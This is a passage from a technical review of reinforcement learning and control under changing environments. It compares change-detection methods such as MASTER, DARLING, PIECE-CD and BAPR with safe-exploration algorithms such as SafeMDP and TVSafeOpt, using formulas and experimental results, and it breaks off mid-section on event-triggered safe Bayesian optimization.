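Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the left-hand side of each test cannot exceed 1. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that the thresholds are much higher than 1 in any run of practical length. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the threshold is at least 34 for Test 1 and at least 11 for Test 2, even for a copy or block that lasts the entire run.

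By their calculation, a run needs at least 1.24 billion rounds before both tests can raise an alarm, although their formula would allow Test 2 alone to raise one after about 80 million. With the functions that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum rises to 143 billion. The regret bound is also uninformative for runs of up to $4\times10^{14}$ rounds, because it is higher than the loss of an agent that earns nothing.

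The figures are even larger for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) puts the minimum at $1.442\times10^{19}$ episodes, which would take more than 450 million years at a thousand episodes a second. For the simplest settings in the paper's own experiments, it puts the minimum at $7.7\times10^{20}$.

Simulation results match the calculation. In the 2024 study, Gerogiannis and colleagues tested MASTER on five-armed bandits over 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs of each problem. MASTER never raised an alarm, while GLR-klUCB, the detect-and-restart algorithm from the previous section, averaged 8.3 alarms in one problem with ten changes. MASTER performed about as well as a bandit algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. Surprisingly, detectors that relied on the bandit algorithm's ordinary choices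 did better than GLR-klUCB with its scheduled probing.

Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) also claim that MASTER's proof contains an error. For each slot, MASTER in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to start a new copy. One lemma uses the coin's original probability even though it is restricted to slots that begin before the block ends. They argue that this restriction changes the probability, because the coins influence when the block ends. In the main text they say they know of no way to fix the error, but in the appendix they say more cautiously that it "could render" the regret bound invalid.

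The objection, as described, is open to question because whether a block is still running when a slot begins depends only on earlier coins and rewards, and the new slot's coin is independent of both. Another condition in the lemma involves the estimate in the slot's first round. That estimate may depend on the new coin, so the proof may need some repair, but this doesn't seem enough to show that the bound is false. If the error is real, it could also affect later work such as *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), which uses a modified version of MASTER. The calculation about the thresholds doesn't depend on the disputed lemma.

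### DARLING: random probing episodes

DARLING, the alternative that Gerogiannis and colleagues propose, tests the rewards and transitions directly. It also wraps around a base algorithm, but keeps learning and detection separate:

1. In most episodes, the base algorithm chooses the actions and learns from them.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode, in which it picks every action uniformly at random. The base algorithm does not learn from these episodes.
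3. For each combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps a history of rewards from the probing episodes. It also keeps a history for each possible next state, adding a 1 if the agent went there and a 0 if it did not.
4. A change detector, in the experiments the GLR test, checks each history whenever it grows. After an alarm, DARLING finishes the episode, deletes all the histories and restarts the base algorithm.

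The transition histories let the detector look for changes in transition probabilities by checking many separate averages. If a door that used to open 90% of the time now opens 20% of the time, the share of ones in the history for the next room falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the detector handles this like any other drop in an average.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove a lower limit on regret. For any algorithm, there is a tabular problem with $N_T$ changes in which its dynamic regret is at least of order

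$$\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}.$$

The proof uses a tree of states that leads to either a good or a bad end state. In each regime, one combination of leaf, action and step gives a slightly better chance of reaching the good end state. An adversary who knows the algorithm can choose the combination it tries least often. This forces regret of about $\sqrt{SAH^3T/N_T}$ in each regime of $T/N_T$ episodes, and $N_T$ times that in total. DARLING's regret bound matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. MASTER's bound, even if its proof is sound, is higher by a factor of $H$.

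DARLING's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, reachability, requires a random probing episode to be in any given state at any given step with probability at least $p_m$. This can't hold for every state at the first step, because the agent starts in one particular state, so the condition presumably covers only the states that are possible at each step. Even then it is demanding, since $p_m$ is at most 1/512 in the ten-cell corridor and halves with each extra cell.

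The second assumption, separability, requires regimes to last long enough for the detector to collect the samples it needs before and after each change. If the algorithm spends a share $\alpha$ of its episodes on probing, collecting $n$ samples of one combination takes roughly $An/(p_m\alpha)$ episodes. The guarantee therefore needs longer regimes when a state is hard to reach.

### What the experiments show

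Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated problems over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. In one tabular problem, the combination lock, the agent has to choose one of two paths and then take the correct action at each step. One path ends in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.25, and each change swaps these rewards. Another problem is a grid of four rooms in which changes swap the rewards of two goals.

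DARLING earned more reward than every competing method in all the problems with abrupt changes, and it also performed well under gradual drift. In the tabular problems, it ran faster than MASTER, taking 0.83 milliseconds per episode. Almost all the experiments violated the two assumptions, so DARLING may be useful well beyond the cases that the theory covers.

However, the settings raise doubts about whether change detection produced these results. Gerogiannis and colleagues give the probing rate after $k-1$ restarts as

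$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt T\,(\ln T)^2}.$$

The combination lock has ten states, two actions and five steps. The formula gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the entire run, so no history can contain more than ten samples. At the stated threshold, the detector needs at least 14 samples to raise an alarm, even if the average jumps from 0 to 1. If the experiment followed the printed formula, DARLING never restarted in this problem, and its advantage must have come from the base algorithm. The experiments may have used a higher rate, but as described they provide little evidence that probing helps.

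They also test transition changes less thoroughly than reward changes. In four of the five tabular problems, the abrupt changes affected only the rewards.

### When probes must be safe

Random probing assumes that every action is acceptable. Suppose that one of five actions is forbidden in every state. A ten-step probing episode takes it at least once with probability

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89,$$

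and takes it twice on average. Over ten probing episodes, a violation is almost certain.

These violations would barely count toward a limit on average cost. If each forbidden action has a cost of 1 and the agent probes once every 5,200 episodes, probing adds about 0.0004 to the average cost per episode.

The obvious remedy is to leave the forbidden action out. Gerogiannis and colleagues do not analyse this, so we have to infer its effect on the guarantee from their definitions. If the ban is permanent, little is lost, because the designer can remove the action from the problem and measure regret against the best policy that obeys the ban. Changes that affect only the forbidden action then no longer matter. The guarantee should carry over as long as random choices among the other four actions still reach all the relevant states often enough.

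If the banned action might become safe, the guarantee no longer covers every relevant change, because the agent cannot learn about that change directly. It is more dangerous when a permitted action becomes harmful, because the agent keeps choosing it at random in probing episodes until the detector has enough evidence, and each sample may cause harm. A list of permitted actions therefore has to remain valid across regime changes. The same problem arises in methods with certified safe sets.

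Taking the risky action less often is a poor compromise. If the agent takes it 1% of the time instead of 20%, the probability of a violation in a ten-step episode falls from 89% to about 10%. But the agent then samples the action 20 times less often, so it takes about 20 times as long to detect a change that affects only that action.

DARLING's version for linear problems suggests a better option. As in the linear bandits of the previous section, a few probes can reveal any change in the unknown weights, which here determine the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. If each state-action pair has $d$ known features, $d$ linearly independent pairs are enough at each step of an episode. If the permitted pairs include $d$ independent ones that can be reached often enough, the agent could in principle detect a change in the effects of a forbidden action without ever taking it. This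 is also an inference, and it relies entirely on the linear model being correct.

The linear version, as designed, is less safe than the tabular one because after every restart it acts at random for a calibration period to find out which pairs it visits most. In one test problem, with seven actions, ten features and ten steps, the formula gives a calibration period of about 56,000 episodes, longer than the whole experiment. Gerogiannis and colleagues skipped calibration in the experiments and chose the pairs directly, but an agent that followed the theory would act at random for a very long time just after a change.

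### Trading reward for faster detection

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proposes gathering extra evidence only when the data already suggest a change. CUSUM detects a change faster when the data differ more between the old and new regimes. The agent's actions affect this difference, so the policy that earns the most reward may be bad at revealing a change.

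Their example is a shop that holds at most five items. When demand is low, the best policy is to keep little stock. If demand then rises, the shop sells out sooner but cannot tell how many customers it turned away. Keeping the shop full reveals the true demand but raises storage costs.

The agent uses both policies. It first learns a good policy and records the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its reward. To detect a fall in reward, it then keeps the score

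$$W_n=\max(0,\ W_{n-1}+\mu_0-R_n-\eta\sigma_0),$$

where $R_n$ is the latest reward and $\eta$ sets how large a fall it tolerates. Below a first threshold, the agent follows its learned policy. Between the first and second thresholds, it switches to the revealing policy and stops updating its value estimates. Above the second, it resets its estimates and learns afresh. A similar score detects a rise in reward.

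A short disturbance can therefore trigger extra caution without erasing what the agent has learned. In one experiment, the thresholds were $3.35\sigma_0$ and $6.67\sigma_0$, with $\eta=0.92$. Ignoring noise and the effect of the policy switch on reward, a fall of $2\sigma_0$ takes the score past the first threshold after four steps and the second after seven. If the disturbance ends after five steps, the agent returns to its learned policy three steps later.

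Chen and colleagues first compared how quickly each policy alone reveals a change. Demand was random, and its average changed at step 1,000. The table gives the average detection delay over 10,000 runs. False alarms occurred in about 1% of runs or fewer.

| Average demand, before and after | Tolerance $\eta$ | Delay with full stock | Delay with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1.8 | 0.92 | 96 | 228 |
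| 4 to 1.8 | 0.7 | 26 | 53 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 49 | 165 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.3 | 19 | 175 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 63 | 344 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.05 | 50 | 225 |

Full stock was always faster, and its advantage was greatest when demand rose. When demand fell, much of the difference could come from the choice of $\eta$. When demand fell from 3 to 1, a lower tolerance reduced the learned policy's delay from 165 steps to 22, close to the 18 steps with full stock.

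In a separate test where demand fell from 4 to 1.8, the two-threshold agent also earned more reward after the change than an agent with one threshold and no revealing policy. These averages exclude runs with false alarms, so they do not reflect any reward lost to unnecessary restarts.

Unlike random probing, this method confines the extra exploration to a policy that the designer can inspect in advance. Keeping full stock is expensive but harmless. In another system, the most revealing policy might be dangerous, and the designer would have to choose a safer one that takes longer to detect a change. Switching policies can also change the reward even when the regime stays the same. If the revealing policy earns less than $\mu_0-\eta\sigma_0$ on average in the old regime, the score will keep rising and the method will confirm a change that never happened.

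The agent also starts gathering evidence only after it detects signs of a change. In the shortcut maze, it would never switch policies, because opening the shortcut doesn't affect the reward it gets on its old route. The method replaces scheduled probing only for changes that already affect reward.

### Detection with neural networks

When the state is a camera image or a set of continuous sensor readings, the agent can't keep a separate history for each state. Lucas Alegre, Ana Bazzan and Bruno da Silva (2021) instead trained neural networks to predict the environment's behaviour and used a form of CUSUM to detect when the current model no longer fit the data. Their agent kept a model and a policy for each regime it had encountered, so it could reuse a policy when its regime returned. MASTER and DARLING would have to learn that policy again.

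In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Christian Steinparz and colleagues (2022) handled change without an alarm by giving the agent a bonus for visiting situations where a learned model made large errors. The agent therefore explores more where the environment has changed, and less as the model improves. Tiwari's later EILS agent adjusts exploration in the opposite way.

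Reactive Exploration can direct the agent to a change much more efficiently than random actions. But its bonus depends only on prediction error, not on possible harm, so after a dangerous change it may lead the agent into situations it should avoid.

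## Detecting change without deliberate probing

Scheduled probing is hard to justify where a random action can do damage, so it matters whether an agent can detect a change from its normal work. Control engineers have studied this question since 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control. When a system is not fully known, every input both steers it and provides information about how it behaves. A driver in an unfamiliar car learns something about the brakes when slowing for each corner, but may also brake hard on an empty road to test them.

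Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance between controlling a system and learning about it, but the calculation is usually too large. Practical controllers either add test inputs, as bandit algorithms do with forced exploration, or rely on data from ordinary inputs. Relying on ordinary inputs is safer, but it can detect a harmful change only if the change affects those data.

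### A regulator that knows the best possible result

Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, study a case where this condition holds. A self-tuning regulator keeps a system's output close to a target while it learns how the system responds. In the simplest version,

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + w_{t+1},$$

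where $y_t$ is the deviation from the target (of a tank's temperature, say), $u_t$ is the input and $w_{t+1}$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. The full model also includes earlier outputs and inputs.

The input $u_t=-(a/b)\,y_t$ cancels the predictable part of the next output and leaves $y_{t+1}=w_{t+1}$. No controller can do better, because the next disturbance is unpredictable. The average squared output of an ideal regulator is therefore $\sigma^2$, the noise floor.

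If the coefficients change to $a'$ and $b'$ and the regulator keeps its old rule, the output follows

$$y_{t+1}=r\,y_t+w_{t+1},\qquad r=a'-b'\,\frac{a}{b}.$$

Its average square rises to $\sigma^2/(1-r^2)$ if $r$ lies between −1 and 1. The table shows some possible changes for a regulator tuned to $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, with $\sigma^2=1$.

| New $a$ | New $b$ | $r$ | Average squared output |
|---|---|---|---|
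| 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | −1.1 | Grows until the input reaches its limit |

The algorithm, PIECE-CD, records the squared output at regular intervals and raises an alarm when the average of the last $m$ records reaches $\sigma^2+\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest rise the designer wants to detect. A second test, for changes like the one in the last row, raises an alarm when the controller requests an input clearly outside the permitted range.

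The regulator does not need to probe because the rise in output that signals the change is also the loss that the change causes. In the fourth row, both coefficients grow by the same factor. The test does not detect this change, but the old rule is still ideal, so nothing is lost. The agent in Sutton's shortcut maze could not detect its loss this way because it observed only the reward it received, not how much it could have received.

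This standard depends on knowing $\sigma^2$, which PIECE-CD assumes is constant. If the disturbances became stronger, the test could raise an alarm even though the regulator was still ideal. The model also omits transients, so a temporary fault that lasts long enough to raise the average would trigger a restart.

### Why exploration follows the alarm

An alarm shows that the old rule no longer fits but not what should replace it. In the example, a change to $a=0.9$, $b=1$ and a change to $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$ both give $r=0.4$, so they produce the same outputs under the old rule. But the ideal input is $-0.9\,y_t$ in the first case and $-2.5\,y_t$ in the second. As long as the input is a fixed multiple of the output, the data are not enough to separate the effect of $a$ from that of $b$.

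PIECE-CD applies random inputs for a block of $H$ steps at the start of the run and after each alarm. It estimates the coefficients from this block, computes a reference rule and returns to normal control. It then refines the rule with every new measurement, but falls back on the reference rule if the refined one differs too much from it. The earlier PIECE algorithm, which was designed for systems that never change, spreads short exploration episodes over the whole run.

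With probability at least $1-\delta$, PIECE-CD raises no false alarms, detects every change in time and has regret of order

$$(C+1)\,\ln\frac{T+1}{\delta}$$

for $C$ changes in $T$ steps. Regret here is the sum of $(y_{t+1}-w_{t+1})^2$, the part of the output that an ideal regulator would have cancelled. For ten changes in a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the expression is about 185, compared with about 3,200 for the square-root rate of bandit algorithms, again leaving out constants.

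Madhusudanarao and Singh contrast this with linear-quadratic control, where the cost also penalizes large inputs. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster showed in 2020 that regret for an unknown system of this kind must grow like $\sqrt T$. The best controller leaves some predictable deviation uncorrected because correcting it would incur too large an input penalty. How much it leaves depends on the unknown coefficients, so there is no known minimum to compare the observed cost with. A high cost may mean either that the controller is wrong or that even the best controller would incur a high cost on that system.

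The logarithmic bound also requires that every change raise the output by at least a fixed amount. For a change of size $\Delta$, the averaging window grows like $1/\Delta^2$ and the loss per step is about $\Delta$, so the total loss before detection grows like $1/\Delta$. Weak changes therefore cause more total loss than strong ones, unless the run ends before they are detected. If changes could be arbitrarily weak, the worst case for this detector would be a $\Delta$ of about $1/\sqrt T$, and the loss would again grow roughly like $\sqrt T$.

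The guarantees are also very loose, and the paper reports no experiments. In one of its examples, $a$ changes from −0.2 to 0.2 and $b$ from 0.2 to 1, with disturbances of ±1 and inputs limited to ±10. Under the old rule, $r$ becomes 1.2, so the output would grow by about 20% a step. For $\delta=0.05$, the formula for the averaging window gives nearly three billion records, and the guaranteed maximum delay is about 5.8 billion steps. In practice, the test on requested inputs would usually raise an alarm within about 20 steps.

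The exploration block still carries some risk, because the controller applies random inputs to a system whose behavior it can no longer predict. PIECE-CD limits the consequences by keeping every input within fixed bounds and requiring that the system be stable without control. In the example just given, the deviation therefore cannot exceed 13.75. This may be acceptable for a tank, but the stability requirement rules out systems such as drones, which fall without active control.

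### Recognising a known fault

A controller may not need to explore even after an alarm if it already knows the possible regimes. BAPR (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) is designed for robots with faulty motor connections and only has to work out which known fault is active. Earlier versions used Bayesian online change-point detection, but the current one does not.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with six motors. In each of four regimes, a different set of three motors ran in reverse. BAPR has one policy, trained for a reference regime, and converts its commands to suit the current fault. If a motor runs in reverse compared with the reference, BAPR reverses the sign of that motor's command. With the right correction, the motors receive the same signals they would have received in the reference regime, so the robot has nothing new to learn.

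To identify the fault, five neural networks estimate from the robot's movement which signals reached its motors. BAPR compares these estimates with the signals that each regime would have produced from the latest command, which gives a score $\ell_t(z)$ for every regime $z$. A sticky mode filter combines the scores over time. It holds a belief $b_t(z)$ in each regime and updates it after every step:

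$$\bar b_t(z)=(1-h)\,b_t(z)+\frac{h}{3}\bigl(1-b_t(z)\bigr),\qquad b_{t+1}(z)\propto \bar b_t(z)^{0.98}\,e^{\ell_t(z)}.$$

The hazard $h$ is the assumed probability of a change at each step. BAPR sets it to 0.002, which implies that regimes last 500 steps on average, although they lasted 250 in the tests. When the filter assigns almost all the probability to one regime, another can overtake it in a single step only if the observed movement is about 1,300 times more likely under the other regime. The exponent 0.98 makes old evidence fade slightly.

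The robot's ordinary running supplies the test signals. If the networks' estimates are exact and the motors run at half strength, the filter needs two steps to switch between regimes that differ in all six motors, and five steps if they differ in only two. These figures use the paper's values for the networks' usual errors. A motor with a command of zero provides no evidence, because reversing the command doesn't change it, but a wrong correction to that motor also does no immediate harm. As with the regulator, the faults with the largest immediate effect are the easiest to detect.

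A short disturbance could still make the filter switch and then switch back. This does much less harm than a false alarm in a restart algorithm, because BAPR discards nothing and returns to the same policy.

### What the HalfCheetah study found

Zhang and colleagues trained ten new policies per method, using a different random seed and 8.4 million steps of experience for each policy. In the tests, the regime changed three times in 1,000 steps.

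| Controller | Average return |
|---|---|
| BAPR's policy with no correction | 340.3 |
| Recurrent ESCP, which infers its context from recent steps | 2,046.0 |
| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard learning method | 2,287.1 |
| RE-SAC-0, a variant of SAC with five value estimators | 2,360.2 |
| BAPR | 3,297.1 |
| BAPR's policy with the true regime given | 3,422.0 |

BAPR beat SAC by an average of 1,009.9 (95% confidence interval 391.7 to 1,628.2), but it did not meet the stricter preregistered success criterion. To meet it, BAPR had to beat each rival with at least eight of the ten seeds and in at least 24 of the 30 combinations of seed and test sequence. It beat SAC with seven seeds and in 23 combinations. The policy given the true regime also had to beat SAC by at least 10% with eight seeds, but did so with only seven.

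The three seeds that lost to SAC did so mainly because the underlying policy was not much better than SAC's, rather than because of detection errors. Even with perfect knowledge of the regime, their returns would have ranged from 2.3% below SAC's to 4.1% above it. Two of them would have narrowly beaten SAC, but small losses from misidentified regimes cancelled those leads.

BAPR first identified a new regime after a median of three steps, but its estimate did not always stay correct. Over the first eight steps after a change, it used the wrong correction 46.8% of the time. These errors only reduced reward, because HalfCheetah runs do not end when the robot stumbles. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy failed the study's safety check on runs that ended early even when given the true regime, although it earned far more reward than SAC.

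BAPR also had information its rivals lacked, because its networks had trained on 178,000 steps labelled with the true regime. In a second study, on a simulated two-joint arm called Reacher, SAC received the same beliefs about the regime as an extra input, which made the comparison fairer. BAPR scored −6.8 to SAC's −14.4 (higher is better) and beat it with all five seeds. Its advantage therefore did not come from the extra information alone.

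The case for the sticky filter is weaker. On Reacher it raised identification accuracy from 51% to 81%, but BAPR scored slightly higher without it, at −6.5, though the difference was within the margin of error. The filter's added delay may have cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

### Recognised and unfamiliar regimes

A controller can use a stored or computed response in a regime it recognises, but it has to learn how to act in an unfamiliar one. BAPR cannot detect an unfamiliar regime because its beliefs in the four known regimes always add up to 1. If a motor fails completely, for example, a command of 0.5 produces no signal. This fits the normal and reversed predictions of 0.5 and −0.5 equally badly, but the filter still has to favour one of the four regimes. No correction to the command would make up for the failed motor, and even a motor at half strength would need a command of 1.6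 to have the normal effect of 0.8, when the maximum is 1. A controller like BAPR needs an extra test of whether the best-fitting regime fits well enough.

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das et al., 2025) shows that a controller can sometimes learn an unfamiliar regime without exploring. ARCADE predicts how a robot will move by adding a learned correction to a standard physical model. The correction is a weighted sum of features from a neural network. During operation, the network stays fixed and only the weights in the sum change.

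At each step, ARCADE considers two possibilities: the regime has continued, or it has just changed. In the second case, it multiplies the precision of its old estimates by $\beta^2$, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.2, for example, 100 earlier observations would count as only four. The old weights remain as a starting point, but new data soon outweigh them. Like Bayesian online change-point detection, ARCADE considers several possible histories of changes instead of committing to one at the first surprising observation.

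ARCADE does not reward informative actions. When its predictions become uncertain, the controller puts more weight on following the planned path. The researchers describe this as a way to avoid situations that the model cannot predict well, though it can also make the controller apply stronger corrections.

In the main experiment, a real quadrotor drone flew a figure of eight with a swinging payload and dropped it in mid-flight. With a 175-gram payload at 2.5 metres per second, the average tracking error was 26.9 centimetres for a fixed model, 13.5 for ARCADE without change detection and 12.0 with it, so most of the improvement came from continuous learning. Change detection mattered more in a simulated test of balancing a pole on a cart, where it reduced the prediction error from 10.28 to 5.83. That test included both a brief push and lasting changes in mass, and the reported results do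 not show whether ARCADE could distinguish between them.

These regimes were only moderately unfamiliar. The network had trained on flights with payloads of 10, 100 and 200 grams, and the test payloads were 75, 125 and 175 grams. An empty drone also differs little from one carrying 10 grams. A broken rotor might produce forces that the fixed features cannot represent with any choice of weights.

The flights also supplied unusually varied data. In a validation flight, the least varied combination of features still varied about a thirteenth as much as the most varied one. A drone hovering in one place would probably learn much less. PIECE-CD needs its block of random inputs to provide enough variation.

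## Exploring only where safety is certified

When ordinary operation does not produce enough data to learn a new regime, the agent has to try unfamiliar actions. A cautious designer will want evidence that each action is acceptable before the agent takes it. One approach allows only moves the agent can probably undo, while another allows only states whose safety can be inferred from nearby measurements. Both rely on data that a regime change can make obsolete.

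### Moves that the agent can undo

To keep an agent out of traps, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow an exploration policy only if the agent could still get home afterwards. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(\text{following } \pi_r \text{ from } S_T \text{ leads home})\bigr]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

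The average covers where the agent might be and what it does not know about the environment. Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher δ is stricter.

The same return policy must work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows that one of two passages leads home, but not which one, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. A way home exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

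Merging the possible environments into one average model is also unsafe. For example, a ramp on the way home may be equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying almost always gets home. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. They instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of return by planning in the average model and subtracting a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move works either always or never, and $p$ is the probability that it works, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$. The agent makes $1/p$ attempts on average in the average model, so the penalties add up to $2(1-p)$ and the bound is $2p-1$. For a ramp that is climbable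 with probability 0.8, the bound is 0.6. The bound doubles the estimated risk of failure, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

At every step, the algorithm finds the return policy with the highest lower bound on the probability of return. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward and exploration bonus among those whose bound is at least δ. This second problem is a CMDP with a constraint on the probability of return in place of a cost limit. The agent takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again.

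Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater permanently. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy (total uncertainty) of its terrain map in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
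|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 requirement only in the average model did equally badly. When many mistakes are irreversible, a safety constraint can therefore improve exploration as well as protect the agent.

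The guarantee over a long run is weaker than the required probability, because the algorithm, as printed, treats the current state as home each time it plans. That probability therefore applies to each new plan, not to all 15,000 steps together.

### Growing a safe set

An agent may be able to return from a state that is unsafe to visit, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) requires both safety and the ability to return. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but has to learn how safe each state is. A state is safe if its safety value is at least $h$. The agent starts with a few states known to be safe, and the algorithm assumes that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

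SafeMDP estimates safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from measurements and becomes less certain further away from them. For each state $s$, the model gives a range of likely values from $l_t(s)$ to $u_t(s)$. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
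2. It keeps only the certified states that the agent can reach in one move from the previous safe set and from which it can return there through certified states.
3. It looks for expanders. An expander is a safe state where a favourable measurement could certify a new state, which means that $u_t(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for some uncertified $s'$.
4. It sends the agent along the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest range, takes a measurement there and updates the model.

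For example, let $h$ be 0.2 and $L$ be 2, and suppose an uncertified state lies 0.3 away from a safe one. The safe state's value must be at least 0.8 to certify its neighbour. If its plausible values range from 0.5 to 0.9, the safe state is an expander and worth measuring, but if they only reach 0.7, no plausible measurement there would certify the neighbour.

Under these assumptions, Turchetta and colleagues prove that the agent will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe state. They also prove that it eventually certifies every state it can safely reach, except those too close to the limit for its measurements to resolve.

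The SafeMDP experiments also used a simulated rover on Martian terrain, in a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill and a crater. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version without expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same time. A version that ignored whether the rover could return safely soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and one that ignored the safety limit crossed the crater's edge. These runs used narrower ranges than the proof requires, so they support the practical method more than the theorem.

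*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) presents a later algorithm that adds rewards. The agent first certifies the safe region and then looks for the best policy inside it, with a rule for ending certification early. If it had to start again after a regime change, it would begin the new regime by certifying safety instead of pursuing reward.

### How a certificate expires

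SafeMDP keeps only the values that each new range shares with all the earlier ones, so the ranges never widen and the safe set never shrinks. This makes sense in a stable environment, but after a change the agent would continue to treat states as safe when they no longer are.

Suppose that the agent measures a safety value of 1.0 at some spot, ignoring noise, and that the required level is 0.2. If safety changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every point within $(1.0-0.2)/2=0.4$ of the spot is safe. If safety can also drift by up to 0.05 per step, the certified radius after $n$ steps is

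$$\frac{1.0-0.2-0.05\,n}{2}.$$

It falls to 0.15 after ten steps and to zero after sixteen. From then on, the agent cannot certify that even the spot where it took the measurement is safe.

A new measurement renews the certificate, so the agent has to keep returning to a place to keep it available. If it visits 20 spots in rotation, one per step, each certificate expires before the next visit. Certificates along the route home can also expire. A state whose safety value is 0.3 above the required level can be part of that route for only six more steps.

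An abrupt regime change follows no such schedule. If safety can fall by 0.8 in a single step, the certificate may already be invalid when the agent next relies on it.

### Letting the safe set move

TVSafeOpt applies a similar calculation to slow changes. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) bases it on SafeOpt, a 2015 method that searches for a system's best settings while staying within a growing safe set. SafeMDP was also modelled on SafeOpt, but SafeOpt chooses settings directly and does not have to travel between states.

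TVSafeOpt makes two changes. Its Gaussian process gives old measurements less influence than recent ones. The designer also supplies a limit $D$ on how much any safety value can change per step. Before each new measurement, the algorithm widens the previous range by $D$ at both ends:

$$[\,l_k(x),u_k(x)\,]=[\,l_{k-1}(x)-D,\ u_{k-1}(x)+D\,]\cap Q_k(x),$$

where $Q_k(x)$ is the range from the updated model. It certifies a setting $x'$ if a setting $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies

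$$l_k(x)-L\,d(x,x')-D\ge h.$$

The extra $D$ allows for one more step of drift. In the example above, it would reduce the radius to zero after fifteen steps instead of sixteen. The safe set can now shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. The proof requires a safe starting point and correct limits on slope and drift, but not a change detector. The performance guarantee is much weaker. It applies only once the environment has stopped changing, and the more drift the designer allows for, the smaller the region in which the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best setting.

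In a synthetic test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth every 50 steps, and the starting point was sometimes outside it. SafeOpt kept treating that point as safe, while TVSafeOpt stopped doing so and followed the disc. TVSafeOpt's total regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

A more realistic simulation involved three gas compressors whose demand, pressure conditions and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and regret was 74.9% higher. Some violations remained despite the guarantee, probably because slope and drift limits are hard to estimate. Li and colleagues therefore also describe a version without these limits. The settings they list for the synthetic test include no such limits, which suggests they used this version in their experiments.

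Drift limits also describe abrupt regime changes poorly. The agent doesn't know when a jump will happen, so $D$ would have to be as large as the biggest possible jump at every step. With $D=0.5$ in the example, a measurement of 1.0 would certify nothing beyond the moment it was taken.

### Resetting after an alarm

Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO) handles abrupt changes with a detector and a backup. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, used it to tune the flight controller of a small drone. After each flight, it compares the measured performance $\hat J$ with the prediction μ for the controller settings θ, and it raises an alarm if

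$$|\hat J-\mu(\theta)|>a\,\sigma(\theta)+w.$$

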